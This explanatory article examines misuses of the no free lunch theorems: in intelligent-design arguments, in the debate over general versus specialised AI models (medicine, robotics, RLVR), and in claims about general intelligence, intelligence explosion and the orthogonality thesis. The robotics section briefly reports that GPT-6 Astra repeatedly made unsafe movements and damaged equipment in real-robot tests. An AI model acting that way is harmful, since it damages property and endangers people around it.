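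The inequality is correct, but the conclusion requires E to be improbable overall, and Dembski gives only its probability under blind search. His own example of rain and wet ground shows the difference. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, rain always wets the ground, and on dry days the ground has a one-in-a-million chance of being wet. The overall probability of wet ground is then slightly above 60%, and the tiny probability on dry days does not imply that rain is rare. The figure of 1 in 10^40 for Dawkins's phrase is like the dry-day figure, because it assumes that nothing guides the letters. To show that favourable landscapes are improbable, Dembski would need the probability of complex life by all routes, including evolution on such landscapes, and nobody knows that probability.

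Another problem is that active information doesn't distinguish a stored answer, like the one in Dawkins's program, from general suitability for a type of problem. In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a discussion on the forum Peaceful Science, critics of the monograph ask how programmers can put an answer they don't know into an evolutionary algorithm. One critic gives the example of the Steiner tree problem, the task of joining a set of points by the shortest network. Marks, Dembski and their colleague Winston Ewert had found signs that someone had tuned a program for this task. But the tuning was the same for every set of points, so it couldn't have contained the answer for any of them.

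### From a good match to a designer

Dembski and his critics can agree on much of the description of natural selection. Dembski wrote in 2022 that it merely siphons information from existing sources. In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009), a critic likewise describes selection as transferring information from the fitness surface into the genome, and points out that this means natural selection works.

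The disagreement is about where the information comes from. Marks has argued that each source of information needs an earlier one, and that this regress leads back to an intelligent designer. Felsenstein quotes this argument in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015) and offers two ordinary sources instead. First, once organisms reproduce and their fitness affects how many offspring they leave, most of the searches in Dembski and Marks's average are no longer possible, including those that ignore fitness or prefer lower fitness. Second, because physical forces weaken with distance, most genes don't interact strongly, so fitness surfaces are much smoother than random ones.

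Ewert conceded part of this. According to *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015), he agreed that weak long-range interactions should make landscapes somewhat smoother and so supply some active information. He doubted that they supply enough to account for biology, but said that neither he nor Felsenstein had proof. The post treats the concession as the end of the argument. It does end the argument from the theorems, because biologists must study organisms to find out how much smoothness evolution needs and how much it has.

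Dembski's inequality also applies to a designer, since he states it for events, objects, structures and hypotheses alike. If F is the existence of a designer who would certainly produce complex life, then F is at least as improbable as complex life. The mathematics provides no reason to exempt the designer from needing a further source, and anyone who does so could exempt the laws of physics in the same way.

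Someone can still ask why the laws of physics allow smooth fitness landscapes, but that question is about the origin of physical laws rather than about evolution. An argument based on it would need a probability for each possible set of laws, which no theorem about search provides.

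## General AI models against specialised ones

People also use the theorems in arguments about AI models, usually to support specialised ones. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite the no free lunch theorem to argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on fewer tasks. But one broadly trained model sometimes beats systems built for a single task, which would be hard to explain if the theorem implied their conclusion.

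The no free lunch theorems can't be used to predict whether a general or a specialised model will do better on a real task. Wolpert showed that all learners perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of labelling, for example, chest X-rays as "healthy" or "diseased". Doctors care about very few of these labellings, and either kind of model could do better on those. Nor does the theorem imply that a general model's breadth must make it worse at any task people want done, since the labellings on which it does worse could all be noise.

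Contests between general and specialised models can still provide evidence about real tasks. If training on one subject improves a model's results on another, the two subjects share structure. A comparison can show this only if the two models differ in little besides the breadth of their training. Generality is also a matter of degree. TabPFN, for example, handles tables on any subject but can't read an X-ray.

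### Early financial and medical models

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on roughly half financial and half general text. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model released the same month, soon beat it on most of the financial tests given to both. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or training budget, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of its lead came from breadth and how much from spending more.

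*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a similar result in medicine. Medprompt, a set of prompting methods, lets a general model, with its parameters unchanged, match or exceed medically trained ones on standard tests. It picks solved questions to serve as examples, has the model write out its reasoning, asks each question several times with the options in a different order, and combines the answers.

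*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found much the same pattern, except that MedGemma, a medical model, often came second. The paper warns against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the models also differed in design, amount of training and overall ability.

### MedGemma and its general twin

MedGemma allows a better comparison because Google made it by further training its general model, Gemma 3, on medical data. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at the same size, 4 billion parameters, and also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. The X-ray figures below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed findings and false alarms, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

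| Test | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 52.4 | 64.1 | 93.9 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 32.6 | 48.1 | 37.0 |
| Tissue slides | 37.1 | 69.8 | 42.7 |
| Skin images | 52.5 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| Retina images | 14.4 | 64.9 | 27.7 |

The first two models have the same design and cost about the same to run, so the extra training must account for the difference between them. Nobody tried an equal amount of extra general training, so these results don't show that medical data worked better. MedGemma had an advantage on every test here except the X-rays, because Google had trained it on other examples from the same sources. The X-ray result is therefore the most informative, and on that test the small medical model beat both general models.

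MedGemma's scores on general tests fell only slightly after it was specialised for medicine, perhaps because Google kept general data in the training mixture and limited medical data to about 12% of it when retraining the language part. The most expensive model in the study required 500 times as much computation as the small MedGemma, which matters to a hospital that wants to run its own model. But even MedGemma scores lower than narrower systems on some tasks, such as several tests of tissue slides.

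MedGemma, a specialised medical model, does less well on open-ended work. In *PsychiatryBench*, it averaged 78.5% across psychiatric tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and identified specific disorders better than nearly all the general models. But it scored 81.7% on writing management plans, against 96.2% for the general model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Opposite verdicts on clinical tools

In June 2026, two studies of AI tools that doctors use reached opposite conclusions. In *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models scored 90% to 97% on 500 exam-style questions, while the clinical tools scored 88% and 90%. On HealthBench, which tests agreement with expert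 clinicians, the general models scored 77 to 88 out of 100 and the clinical tools 61 to 63. Twelve clinicians, who didn't know which system had written each answer, also preferred the general models' answers to 100 real queries.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared unlabelled answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

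Progress in general models can't explain the reversal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both studies and the study that OpenEvidence won used newer versions of the other two general models. The source of the questions and the choice of judges are more likely explanations. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), Simon Spichak describes the objections to the first study. The general models may have seen the exam and HealthBench questions in training, a panel of AI models graded those tests, and ranking answers to the real queries holistically may have rewarded fluent writing. The second study took its questions from OpenEvidence's own users, and OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians. OpenEvidence still led, but by less, among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on questions from HealthBench.

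A third comparison also favoured the clinical tools. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 1,100 tasks from requests that physicians had sent to specialists. Experts rated the possible actions for benefit and harm. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly by leaving out something the patient needed. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models' results and worsened the tools', but the tools stayed ahead as a group.

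All three studies compare products, so they can't separate the effect of medical training from that of the software around a model. The four tools in the study by Wu and colleagues look up medical documents before answering, and the makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose which models they use. A clinical tool could be a general model with a well-chosen set of documents, and its success would then be evidence that the documents help.

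### Robots

The contrast is sharper in robotics, because specialised robot programs have learned from recorded movements, while a language model has learned mostly from text and images. A program that turns camera images and instructions into movements is called a *policy*. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra controlled two simulated robot arms on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. Over 2,100 trials, it had a higher average success rate than any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. The table compares it with the best of those policies, DM0.5.

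| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

DM0.5 leads in three of the five categories, and it would also have the higher average if each of those three counted one and a half times as much as the other two. The benchmark's weights act as a prior over problems, and the ranking depends on how well each system's strengths match them, as in Wolpert and Macready's inner-product formula. A factory that fits tubes into racks would give precision far more weight, and on that task DM0.5 succeeded 59% of the time while Astra never succeeded.

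The comparison isn't quite even, because Astra received written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring stages and the specialised policies did not. Broad training alone is also not enough, since the general model GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of trials with the same controls. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

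*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tests Astra alone and together with π0.5, a specialised policy. In the combined system, π0.5 proposes movements and Astra accepts or corrects them. The RoboLab tests mostly involve picking up objects with one arm, and the last row covers robot hands with fingers.

| Tests | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
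|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, success rate | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, success rate | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Robot hands, score out of 100 | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

π0.5's results seem to depend heavily on whether it had been trained on the task. RoboLab supplies no training data for its tasks, so π0.5 had to rely on what it had learned elsewhere, and it lost badly. For the robot hands, the team trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each task, and it easily beat Astra. The RoboDojo row understates π0.5's performance because the team deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 had done poorly. The π0.5 figure in that row comes from published results.

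The combined system did best in two of the three rows, even though Astra supplied only about 14% of its movements on RoboDojo and 12% with the robot hands. Astra requires a lot of computation. Fifty RoboDojo attempts used 625 million tokens with π0.5 and 1.13 billion without it. In a walking test, Astra needed nearly three hours of computation for 30 seconds of movement, and this was possible only because the simulator paused while Astra worked. *VICTR* (2026), which includes a small trial of Astra on a two-armed robot, likewise found it a capable planner but judged robot-specific policies better at physical execution.

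Later general models have improved quickly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. It was perfect at playing given melodies on a toy piano, but none of the models tested got a full load of laundry into a washing machine. The test compared language models only with one another, though people sometimes treat the result as a win over specialised robots.

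Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot benchmarks, is a better source for that claim. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above every dedicated robot policy. However, on the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

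### Chess and proteins

Specialised programs have done especially well where the task has exact rules or uses one well-understood kind of data. The strongest chess players are engines such as Stockfish, which only plays chess and can examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. Goldfeder and colleagues note that it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever.

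DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Its designers built knowledge of proteins into the network. For instance, it compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together.

These successes don't show that general *methods* perform worse than specialised ones. AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and in 2017 it beat the version of the chess program Stockfish that DeepMind tested it against. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the general method produced specialised players.

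### Why general models win when they do

A general model can often gain a specialist's ability by using the specialist as a tool. A language model that can run Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish does, and the combined robot system gets most of its movements from π0.5. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. A win by such a combination is evidence that the general model chooses and directs its tools well, but it can't show that broad training makes the tools unnecessary.

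None of these comparisons rules out larger budgets as another explanation. The companies behind the leading general models can spend far more on data and computation than most makers of specialised systems. The two versions of Gemma come closest to a controlled test because they share a design and a size, but the medical version had more training. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would have to train two models of the same size with the same amount of computation, one on many subjects and the other on a single subject. Without such a test, GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT and Astra's lead over the robot policies can't show that breadth itself is an advantage.

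Skills may transfer between tasks because the tasks share structure. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra's skill at building three-dimensional models on a computer led people to try it on robots. Playground found that among 21 language models, those that were better at coding usually controlled robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (where 1 would mean identical rankings). Transfer would produce this correlation, but so could larger training budgets that improved both skills separately.

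The newest models at the top of Playground's ranking complicate the case for transfer. On an Elo-like scale, GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Playground suspects that the companies trained these models specifically to control robots, though its public results don't show whether they did. If they did, these general models are partly specialised.

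### Trade-offs inside one model

Even if a general model can match specialists, improving it at some problems might make it worse at others. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that this must happen under certain conditions. RLVR (*reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, making whatever led to correct answers more likely. Researchers have found that RLVR raises the share of problems a model solves on the first try, but that the same model without RLVR can solve more when both versions get many tries.

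In Liu's mathematical description, a model has a fixed set of strategies and picks one at random for each attempt. Training changes only the probabilities of the strategies, which must add up to 100%. Suppose that, of four problems, strategy A always solves the first three and never the fourth, while strategy B solves only the fourth. Before training, the model picks A 70% of the time and B 30%. Training raises A to 90%, which lowers B to 10%.

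| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first try | 60% | 70% |
| Solved within ten tries | 99% | 91% |

Average first-try success rises, but success on the fourth problem falls because the model now tries B only a tenth of the time. Liu's theorem shows that whenever each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, any change that raises average first-try success must lower success on at least one problem. The theorem still holds if other strategies occasionally solve those problems.

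A trade-off is unavoidable if and only if one can give every problem a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted success. In the example, the first three problems get a weight of 1 and the fourth a weight of 3, so A and B both score 3. This condition resembles the original no free lunch theorem because the strategies tie under some prior over the problems, though that prior needn't be uniform.

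A free lunch exists if one strategy does at least as well as every other on every problem and better on some, since choosing it more often costs nothing. It can also exist when each strategy is the best at something. In Liu's example, the three strategies succeed at these rates:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
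| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If we move probability to C, taking three parts from A for every two from B, performance stays the same on problem 1 and improves on the other two. This is possible because C is nearly as good as the specialists on their own problems.

A loss on one problem also doesn't guarantee that the untrained model will catch up on average after many tries. To guarantee that, Liu has to add the condition that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. The paper's subtitle omits these conditions and presents every first-try gain as having a drawback.

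Published results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, are also mixed. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained version led the untrained one by 14.9 percentage points on the first try and by 3 points with 64 tries, but trailed it by 0.8 points with 256. On MATH500, another problem set, the untrained version was still behind after 256 tries.

The theorem's main limitation is its assumption that the model uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. Liu proves that if each problem has its own independent mix, the untrained model never overtakes the trained one. Real language models read the problem before choosing a strategy. If a model can recognise which kind of problem it has, it can follow a combined strategy of using A on the first kind and B on the second, which beats using either alone. The theorem also assumes that each strategy's success rate is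 fixed, so it doesn't apply to training that teaches a model a new method or makes it better at an old one.

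## Whether the theorems limit general intelligence and very powerful optimizers

Some writers go further than recommending specialised models and argue that the theorems make general intelligence impossible. If they are right, nobody will ever build a machine far more capable than people at almost everything.

### Beating chance on every problem

François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network software Keras, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Chollet objected that no general ability exists for such a process to increase:

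1. A general intelligence would do better than chance across all possible problems.
2. By the no free lunch theorem, no algorithm does.
3. Therefore general intelligence doesn't exist, and every intelligence is specialised for particular problems.

In Chollet's examples, a Go program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human.

The theorem supports the second premise if "across" means "on average over", but critics reject the first. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separates two meanings of "general". A general proof in mathematics covers every case, but someone who says Boston generally has nice weather allows for exceptions. The theorem rules out only an intelligence that is general in the first sense. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Byrnes adds that inventing technology is very different from predicting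 die rolls, the kind of problem that dominates the theorem's average.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the most detailed reply in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It compares rules for predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, *Laplace's rule of succession*, learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

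(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This is 1/2 before the first toss and 5/6 after four heads in a row. The table shows each rule's average log loss over 1,000 tosses, in bits (lower is better).

| Coin | Always 50% heads | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,004 |
| 73% heads | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 7% heads | 1,000 | 1,789 | 371 |

A fair coin makes all 2^1000 sequences equally likely, so the first row is the average over every possible sequence. No rule beats 50–50 on that average, and Laplace's rule does about 4 bits worse. On the biased coins, Laplace's rule beats 50–50 by 154 and 629 bits without being given the bias in advance. Someone who expects biased coins can therefore call Laplace's rule more general than the 73% rule and more useful than 50–50, even though it does slightly worse than 50–50 on average over all sequences.

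A person is more general than Laplace's rule. If the coin repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads and loses more than 900 bits over 1,000 tosses, while a person who notices the pattern loses only a few. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff's predictor, which no one can run, as more general than a person.

This ranking depends on the prior, as Wolpert argues again in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021). Yudkowsky accepts this and ranks the predictors only for a world with regularities like ours. People can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because past experience is still a guide to the future there. In a universe where it wasn't, they and everything else would fail.

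Yudkowsky's other reply, in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, is that a theorem that ruled out machine intelligence would also rule out human intelligence, because a human brain is a physical system too.

Chollet can accept this, because he has already said that human intelligence is specialised. But then the argument no longer counts against powerful AI. A species "specialised in being human" has invented vaccines, nuclear weapons and computers, and a machine with the same specialisation could invent such things too. Byrnes imagines a single AI that does the work of every researcher in the world, thinks 1,000 times faster and copies itself at will. Such an AI is consistent with the theorem. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Chollet later wrote that human intelligence is general "in a limited sense".

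Chollet also asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use eight arms. The answer depends on the kind of inductive bias the brain has. It might be like the 73% rule, which never changes, or like Laplace's rule after 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails, which also starts at 73% but can learn. After 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the second rule's estimate would fall to about 13%. The theorems imply that every learner needs some bias, but not which kind. Yudkowsky adds that people could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

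### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

A different argument starts from limited resources. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are specialised, though they think of themselves as general, and that they are bad at chess because they have a poor memory for possible moves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence.

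Hassabis accepted that the no free lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His reason was that brains and large AI models are approximately *Turing machines*, idealised computers that can run any program. He also thought it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

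Hassabis's claim conflates two abilities. A Turing machine can run any program, but a learner has to work out from data which program to run. By Putnam's argument, no computable learner can do this for every computable sequence, so "anything computable" is too strong. The exceptions are contrived, though, and hardly matter in practice.

LeCun and three colleagues then put the case for specialisation in writing. Goldfeder and colleagues define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and take Hassabis's general intelligence to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. They deny that humans have either, since a person with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument against true generality in machines runs roughly as follows:

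1. Any system has a finite amount of energy.
2. A truly general system would have to divide it among infinitely many tasks.
3. The energy for each task would then approach zero.
4. A system that concentrates on finitely many tasks will do better at them, so true generality isn't feasible.

The energy argument is separate from the no free lunch theorem, although Goldfeder and colleagues present it as another way of framing the theorem. The theorem doesn't depend on energy, and would hold even for a searcher with unlimited energy and unlimited computing time between evaluations. The conclusions also differ. Under the theorem, a specialist and a generalist tie on average over all tasks, while under the energy argument the specialist wins on its chosen tasks. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise points out that a conclusion about real systems requires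 an added limit on some resource, such as training time or the number of parameters.

The energy argument could still be right without the theorem's support. Its weak point is the assumption that energy spent on one task doesn't help with the others. A program of a few lines can add any two whole numbers that fit in memory. The effort of writing it is zero per sum when divided among infinitely many possible sums, yet the program gets them all right. Running it takes energy only for the sums that someone asks for.

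Most tasks share less than that. Suppose a technician has 180 hours to learn to repair twenty models of espresso machine. If nothing carries over from one model to another, each gets nine hours. If the technician spends 80 hours on pumps and boilers that all the models share, and splits the rest equally, every model gets 85 hours of useful training. A specialist who spent all 180 hours on one model would still know more about it, but perhaps not much more, if they learned little in the last 95 hours. The LessWrong post makes this point about diminishing returns. Accuracy at arithmetic can't exceed 100%, so a generalist with enough resources can get arbitrarily close to the best specialist.

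Goldfeder and colleagues concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they reply that tasks can also interfere, which researchers call *negative transfer*. This happens when tasks compete for room in the network or when an adjustment that helps one makes another worse. They also note that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. But this describes how a general system might be organised inside and gives no reason to think that a single system can't do several tasks. Their own example allows for such a system, since they say that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist *unless* it contains specialised parts.

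Their better argument is that planning is difficult. Even simple forms of planning are intractable in the worst case, so nobody should expect an agent to plan well in arbitrary environments with little computation. This is a real limit on universal intelligence, and it comes from complexity theory. As they say, it doesn't make planning impossible in practice.

The analogy with biology is less convincing. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that organisms suited to many environments are rarely the best in any one of them. But animals have to fuel their brains with food, and human brains run on about 20 watts and have to fit through a birth canal. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that such trade-offs in evolved brains need not constrain machines.

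Byrnes, answering the neuroscientist Blake Richards, questions what counts as doing a task. Richards had argued from the theorem that an AI can't be good at literally everything. He granted that people care about a much smaller set of tasks, and that humans prove that their own level of generality is possible. But he doubted that one system would ever predict protein structures, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about someone's grandmother.

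Byrnes suggests changing each item to *building a system* that does it. Folding proteins and directing traffic take largely different skills, but building systems to do them takes many of the same ones, such as reading the literature, running experiments and hiring help. An AI with those skills that couldn't fold proteins would download AlphaFold or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, try to invent it. It could also copy itself or train a specialist. Richards wondered whether such a collection would count as one general intelligence. For most practical purposes the answer matters little, since the collection can do the work either way.

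Goldfeder and colleagues propose something close to this. They want researchers to aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it learns. By limiting the goal to useful tasks, they set aside the random functions, as Byrnes and Yudkowsky do. Their dispute with Hassabis is therefore mostly about the word "general" and which methods will work. LeCun doesn't object to breadth as such. In a 2026 conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, he called the models that work well for proteins specialised and mentioned a hope for more generic ones.

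### An optimizer that could pursue any goal

The third argument concerns goals. Many writers on AI risk accept the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Some critics think the theorem makes this impossible:

1. A very powerful optimizer could pursue any goal.
2. A goal assigns a value to every possible state of the world, so it's an objective function.
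3. Averaged over all objective functions, no algorithm beats blind search.
4. Therefore an optimizer that could pursue any goal would do no better than blind search.

The laws of physics restrict which states are possible but not how much an agent might value each one, so the usual reply that the world is structured doesn't seem to work here.

The argument fails because it treats the goal as a black box. Suppose a drinks machine has three buttons, one each for tea, coffee and cocoa. A customer may like or dislike each drink, so there are eight possible goals. A customer who knows what they like and which button gives which drink gets a drink they like on the first press for seven of the eight goals, failing only if they dislike all three drinks. A black-box searcher, who finds out whether they like a drink only by tasting it, succeeds on the first press for four of the eight. The customer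 therefore does better than blind search on average over all eight goals.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the proof assumes that the searcher's first choice is the same for every objective function, and the customer's first choice depends on the goal.

An agent that knows its goal still has to learn how its actions affect the world, but what it learns is useful for other goals too. A customer who doesn't know the buttons can identify all three with two presses, and this is enough for all eight goals. Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. Their agent moves among S states and has A actions to choose from in each. It explores in episodes of H steps without being told what counts as success, and afterwards receives any number of goals in the form of reward functions. To come within ε of the best possible result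 on every one, it needs a number of episodes of order

S²A × (a power of H) / ε²

ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of goals doesn't appear in the formula. The result covers only environments with a limited number of states, and Jin and colleagues left the extension to methods that generalise across states for later work. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) explains why engineers want this ability: they often design rewards by hand, and may have to try several before one produces the behaviour they intended.

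The argument also rests on a misreading of the orthogonality thesis. According to a comment on a forum summary of *Orthogonality is expensive*, the thesis is that for any goal, some possible agent would pursue it. It doesn't require one agent to be ready for every goal. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to win at chess and, with a different reward, would have learned suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. The two goals are nearly opposite, but the same learning method works for both because the board and the moves stay the same.

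Knowing a goal doesn't always make it easy to achieve. Someone can want a password that produces a given hash and still have no better method than trying passwords. An agent also can't have just any goal, because most ways of valuing 2^100 outcomes, like most functions on that many points, are too large to store.

A weaker form of the argument is more plausible. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that being ready for every goal takes far more resources, because the agent has to learn and remember things that don't matter for its present goal. Many AI systems instead learn directly which actions earn their reward, which takes fewer resources but leaves them badly prepared for a different reward. Jin and colleagues' bound supports this. For one reward known in advance, the number of episodes grows with S instead of S², so in a world of 1,000 states, preparing for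 every goal can take about 1,000 times as much exploration. Millidge attributes the extra resources needed to the no free lunch theorem, but like the argument about finite energy, this is a claim about resources, and it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps a single goal.

### What an arbitrarily powerful optimizer still couldn't do

Some limits do hold for any optimizer. Suppose someone chooses an encryption key by tossing a coin 128 times, and the only way to find it is to try guesses one at a time. This is a search for a hidden optimum among about 3.4 × 10^38 equally likely keys, so no amount of intelligence would improve the order of the guesses.

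The only known way to reduce the number of evaluations is to use a quantum computer, which can evaluate many keys in superposition. *Grover's algorithm* takes about the square root of the number of keys in steps, roughly 10^19 here, but doubling the key length restores the original difficulty. The limit applies only to guessing, and a clever attacker might instead find a flaw in the encryption method or persuade the owner to hand over the key.

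Missing information is a broader limit. If one of N settings is good, all are equally likely, and an optimizer has received b bits of information about which it is, the chance that its first guess is right is at most

2^b / N

With b bits of information, an optimizer can distinguish only 2^b cases and make one guess in each. With 1,000 settings and three bits, its chance of guessing the right setting is at most 0.8%, however good it is. It can collect more information by experimenting, but faster thinking can't always shorten experiments, such as a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

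An optimizer also needs a prior that fits the world. Even Solomonoff's predictor would do worse than guessing in a world that systematically avoided patterns. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that the sequences that offset a good algorithm's success elsewhere may be fully random or designed to trick it. Nature has no reason to trick the algorithm, but a competitor might. The competitor would have to calculate each prediction in advance, which takes about as much computation as the algorithm itself uses.

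Arbital compares the theorems to the second law of thermodynamics, which can also be seen as a no free lunch theorem. The second law prevents perpetual motion because it applies to the universe we live in. Other impossibility results hold only over a range of cases that mostly don't occur in nature. For example, predicting a protein's lowest-energy shape is, roughly speaking, NP-hard in general, but living things use proteins that reliably fold the same way.

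### How far a machine could exceed people

We can't infer from these limits how far AI could surpass humans, because people face the same limits. For example, a person can't guess a random key either. AI's greatest possible lead on a task is the gap between human performance and the best possible performance, and the theorems don't measure that gap.

The distance varies enormously by task. It is zero for predicting a fair coin toss, where no machine will ever beat a person. In Go it was large. People had studied the game for thousands of years, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, starting from only the rules. No known theorem could have predicted this, and none exists for scientific research or running a company.

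A machine could also surpass people just by thinking faster. Byrnes estimates that silicon chips are about 10 million times faster than brains. Even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than evolution at making the parts work in parallel, a machine could still think 100 times faster than a person. The theorems don't account for thinking time, so they don't limit this advantage.

A theorem about more realistic problems could still set a limit. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the existing theorems as uninteresting because no one needs an intelligence that works in every environment. But it raises the possibility of a stronger result, that an intelligence that works well in *most* environments is very hard to produce. The post cites institutions' persistent blind spots as a hint of this, but doesn't claim to prove it.

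### From possible to built

Showing that an impossibility argument fails doesn't show that someone will build the machine. Yudkowsky says that his reply to Chollet doesn't make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, and that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Human-level intelligence is physically possible, since human brains have it, but engineers may not discover how to reproduce it, it may be too expensive, or governments may not allow it.

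Byrnes expects someone to build it, because preventing that would mean stopping everyone on earth, forever, from solving a scientific problem and writing down the answer. His reason concerns people and institutions rather than the theorems, and it leaves the timing open. Hassabis, who defends general intelligence in principle, said in Davos in January 2026 that existing systems were "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). Later that year, according to The Decoder, he thought it possible within five years, while LeCun maintained that current AI isn't intelligent.
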